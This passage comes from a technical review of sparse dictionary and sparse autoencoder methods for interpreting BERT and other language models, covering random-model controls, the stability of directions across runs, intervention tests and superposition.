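Factors that respond to one word, such as "mind" or "park", are weaker evidence of what BERT learned, because an untrained network might produce them too. The factor for plants is better evidence, because it groups "tree" with "plant", and random token vectors would give those words nothing in common. But that similarity may already be present in BERT's trained token vectors, so the right control would be a random model that keeps those vectors. Unit conversions and repeated song titles involve many different tokens, so an untrained network is less likely to produce a factor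 for them.

The verb "left" is harder to judge. Even self-attention with random weights mixes in neighbouring words, so "he left" and "the left" would produce different hidden states. Only the experiment would show whether a single factor could then separate the verb from other uses as well as factor 30 does.

Berend's method has a similar gap. Using SemCor's labels, it beat the most-frequent-sense baseline by 10.5 points. Running the same steps on an untrained BERT would show how many of those points come only from access to the neighbouring words.

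### Random dictionaries for a trained model

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model and made the dictionary random instead. They mainly used Google's language model Gemma-2-2B and dictionaries of 73,728 directions. In one version, each direction stayed at its random starting value while the rest of the autoencoder learned when to activate it. In another, the directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.

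Directions that could move only a little during training did almost as well as fully trained ones. They explained 79% of the variance, against 85% for fully trained directions, and their descriptions predicted activations with an accuracy of 0.88, against 0.90.

These directions were only partly random. A cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by up to 37 degrees. In the model's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any given pattern, but turning it 37 degrees toward that pattern gives the two a cosine of about 0.6. When the directions were held fixed, explained variance fell to 58%, so learning them does help.

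Cunningham and colleagues had found that learned directions were much easier to describe than random ones in early layers. The two results are compatible, because their random directions had no trained encoder to determine when each was active. In the BERT studies, the optimisation that computes the codes determines this. Researchers could therefore easily run the stricter control on BERT. They would give FISTA a dictionary of random directions, which needs no training, and mix the resulting examples with those of learned factors before anyone names them.

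### Would a second run find the same directions?

Yun and colleagues present results from a single dictionary. Berend trained dictionaries of three sizes and got similar accuracy from each, but dictionaries can be equally accurate even if their directions differ.

Paulo and Belrose tested the stability of sparse autoencoders by training two on the same layer of Pythia-160M. Each had 32,768 directions and saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the random starting weights differed. An algorithm paired each direction in one autoencoder with a different direction in the other, choosing the pairs that gave the highest average cosine similarity. Each direction has two vectors, one that detects a pattern and one that rebuilds it. Paulo and Belrose counted a direction as shared if both vectors led to the same partner, each with a similarity of at least 0.7.

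By this measure, the dictionaries shared 42% of their directions. Dictionaries of 131,000 directions trained on the larger model Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Training more dictionaries reduced the share of unmatched directions only slowly. Among nine dictionaries trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the directions in any one still had no match in the other eight.

Shared directions had better descriptions on average, but some unmatched ones were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. Its closest available partner in the other dictionary responded to fragments of longer words. Clear examples therefore don't guarantee that another run would find the same direction.

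The dictionary for BERT was probably more stable than these. Overlap between runs was higher for smaller dictionaries and for autoencoders with the kind of sparsity penalty used in the BERT studies. Earlier studies of GPT-2 with that penalty and smaller dictionaries had found that runs shared more than 90% of their directions. Training took two days, so Yun and colleagues could feasibly have done a second run.

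A direction that appears in only one run may still reflect a real pattern. Suppose hidden states contain 10,000 recurring patterns and the dictionary has room for 2,000. Two runs could select different ones. One run could also have a single direction for military matters where another has separate directions for battles and warships. Such differences would undermine claims about how many factors BERT has, or about "the" factor for repetition, but not the claim that its hidden states contain a direction that tracks the verb "left". Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the hidden states rather than a full list of the features a model uses.

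### Changing a direction and measuring the output

LIME alters the text and records how a factor responds, while Berend's PMI scores measure how often a direction and a label occur together. Neither method changes a direction inside BERT and measures the effect on its predictions.

Cunningham and colleagues ran such an intervention in 2023. Their test sentences mention two people, such as Alice and Bob, and end with "Alice gave a snack to", so the model should continue with "Bob". The procedure was:

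1. Run the model on a version of the sentence with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob", and save the coefficients c̄ at one layer.
2. Run the original sentence up to the same layer and compute its coefficients c.
3. Choose a set of directions F, and at each token replace the hidden state x with x + Σ (c̄ⱼ − cⱼ)fⱼ, where the sum covers only the directions fⱼ in F.
4. Run the remaining layers and measure how far the predictions still are from those for the "Vanessa" sentence.

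If the directions in F carry the relevant name, the model should now favour "Vanessa". At layer 11 of Pythia-410M, changing a few sparse directions brought the predictions closer to the target, with smaller edits, than changing the same number of principal components (the directions in which the hidden states vary most). A dictionary trained without a sparsity penalty didn't have these advantages. But dictionaries trained with stronger penalties rebuilt the hidden states less accurately, which left a larger gap between the predictions and the target, however many directions were changed.

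They also removed single directions. Removing one that was active on apostrophes mainly lowered the score of "s" as the next token, as expected if the model uses that direction to complete words like "let's". For another direction, which predicts a closing bracket, they switched off directions in the previous layer one at a time and recorded which removals weakened it. This kind of test could show whether BERT builds its biography factor from earlier factors for names and dates.

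To test whether BERT uses the factor for "left" to recognise the verb, someone could mask "building" in "the mob left the building" and subtract the factor from the hidden state of "left" at layer 4. If BERT does use the factor this way, it should assign lower probabilities to words for places at the masked position. Subtracting an unrelated factor of the same strength should have less effect.

### Why a successful edit can still mislead

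Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, reviewed 138 studies and set out how much evidence different claims need. They rate the evidence for a descriptive label as weak if it comes only from selected examples, and as moderate if the label successfully predicts new positive and negative examples. By this standard, most of the labels for transformer factors have weak support, though the one for the verb "left" has stronger support.

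A targeted edit that has the predicted effect is moderate evidence for a claim about mechanism. Stronger evidence requires checking whether other pathways could produce the same result and whether the reconstruction itself caused damage. Replacing a hidden state with an edited reconstruction also deletes everything the code missed, which alone may change the model's output. Researchers can avoid this by adding only the difference between the new and old codes, as Cunningham and colleagues had already done in their test with names.

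Even then, an edit can work through a route that the model doesn't normally use, a point Lamsiyah and colleagues take from work by Makelov and colleagues. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers. The first is 1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones, but later layers ignore it. The second is always 0, but the output depends on it. A positive review then has the state (1, 0) and a negative one has (−1, 0). If we transfer the positive review's value along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 to the negative review, the negative review's state becomes (0, 1). The output changes, so the diagonal direction looks like the model's representation of sentiment, although the model never used the first number and the second was always 0 before the edit.

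Removing a direction can also fail to show that the model uses it. If the model has another route to the same answer, the answer may not change.

Random dictionaries make edits even harder to interpret. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether edits could change one fact about a subject, such as which country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language its people speak. Fully trained dictionaries scored 0.72 and the near-random ones 0.73. Dictionaries with completely fixed random directions scored 0.57 to 0.62, so they still managed many of the edits. A successful edit is therefore better evidence for a learned direction if random directions fail at the same task.

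A sparse dictionary can also be useful without explaining the model. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe LangSAE (Kim and colleagues, 2026), which applies a sparse autoencoder to multilingual-e5, a text encoder like BERT. LangSAE removes the directions associated with particular languages from each passage's vector, which makes it easier to find matching texts across languages. This improvement shows that the directions carry information about language, but not that the encoder relies on them. Because each vector summarises a whole passage, we can also learn little from it about the hidden states of single tokens.

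A dictionary isn't the best tool for some purposes. In a test of steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct towards a chosen output language, directions from a sparse autoencoder scored 42.3, while a simpler method that takes the difference between average hidden states scored 84.5. The two methods edited different layers, so the dictionary may not be responsible for the whole gap.

### Superposition

Yun and colleagues use "superposition" in their title to mean only that a hidden state is a weighted sum of factors. They don't explain why BERT would store more patterns than a hidden state has dimensions.

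*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage and colleagues, 2022) offered an explanation. As Cunningham and colleagues summarise it, a network may learn more features than a layer has dimensions. A layer with 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at right angles to each other, so the features can't all have perpendicular directions. The network can instead use directions that overlap slightly, but this works only if few features are active at once.

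When feature directions overlap, interference grows with the number of active features. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.036, positive or negative. If 30 features are active with a strength of 1, and a later layer measures the activation along the direction of an absent feature, the overlaps partly cancel and typically produce a false signal of about 0.036 × √30, or 0.2. This is easy to distinguish from a real signal of 1. With 500 active features, the false signal is typically about 0.8, which makes an absent feature hard to distinguish from a present one. Learned directions could interfere somewhat less than random ones.

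If this account is right, sparse coding suits the problem, because it looks for a large set of directions and represents each hidden state with only a few of them. The account would also explain why single coordinates of BERT's hidden states have no clear meaning. But a successful dictionary doesn't confirm it. Cunningham and colleagues found that dictionaries with fewer directions than dimensions were about as interpretable as larger ones, and random networks can pass on sparse structure from their inputs without having learned any features. When Cunningham and colleagues varied the sparsity penalty, accuracy and sparsity traded off smoothly, and no one dictionary stood out. They take this as some evidence that there isn't a single correct way to divide up the hidden states.

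Their method followed from this theory and from a 2022 report by Sharkey and colleagues, which they name as their motivation. They say it is similar to that of Yun and colleagues, whom they list among the few who had already learned sparse dictionaries from trained models. They don't cite Berend, who had already measured how well sparse codes of a transformer's hidden states match human-labelled meanings.
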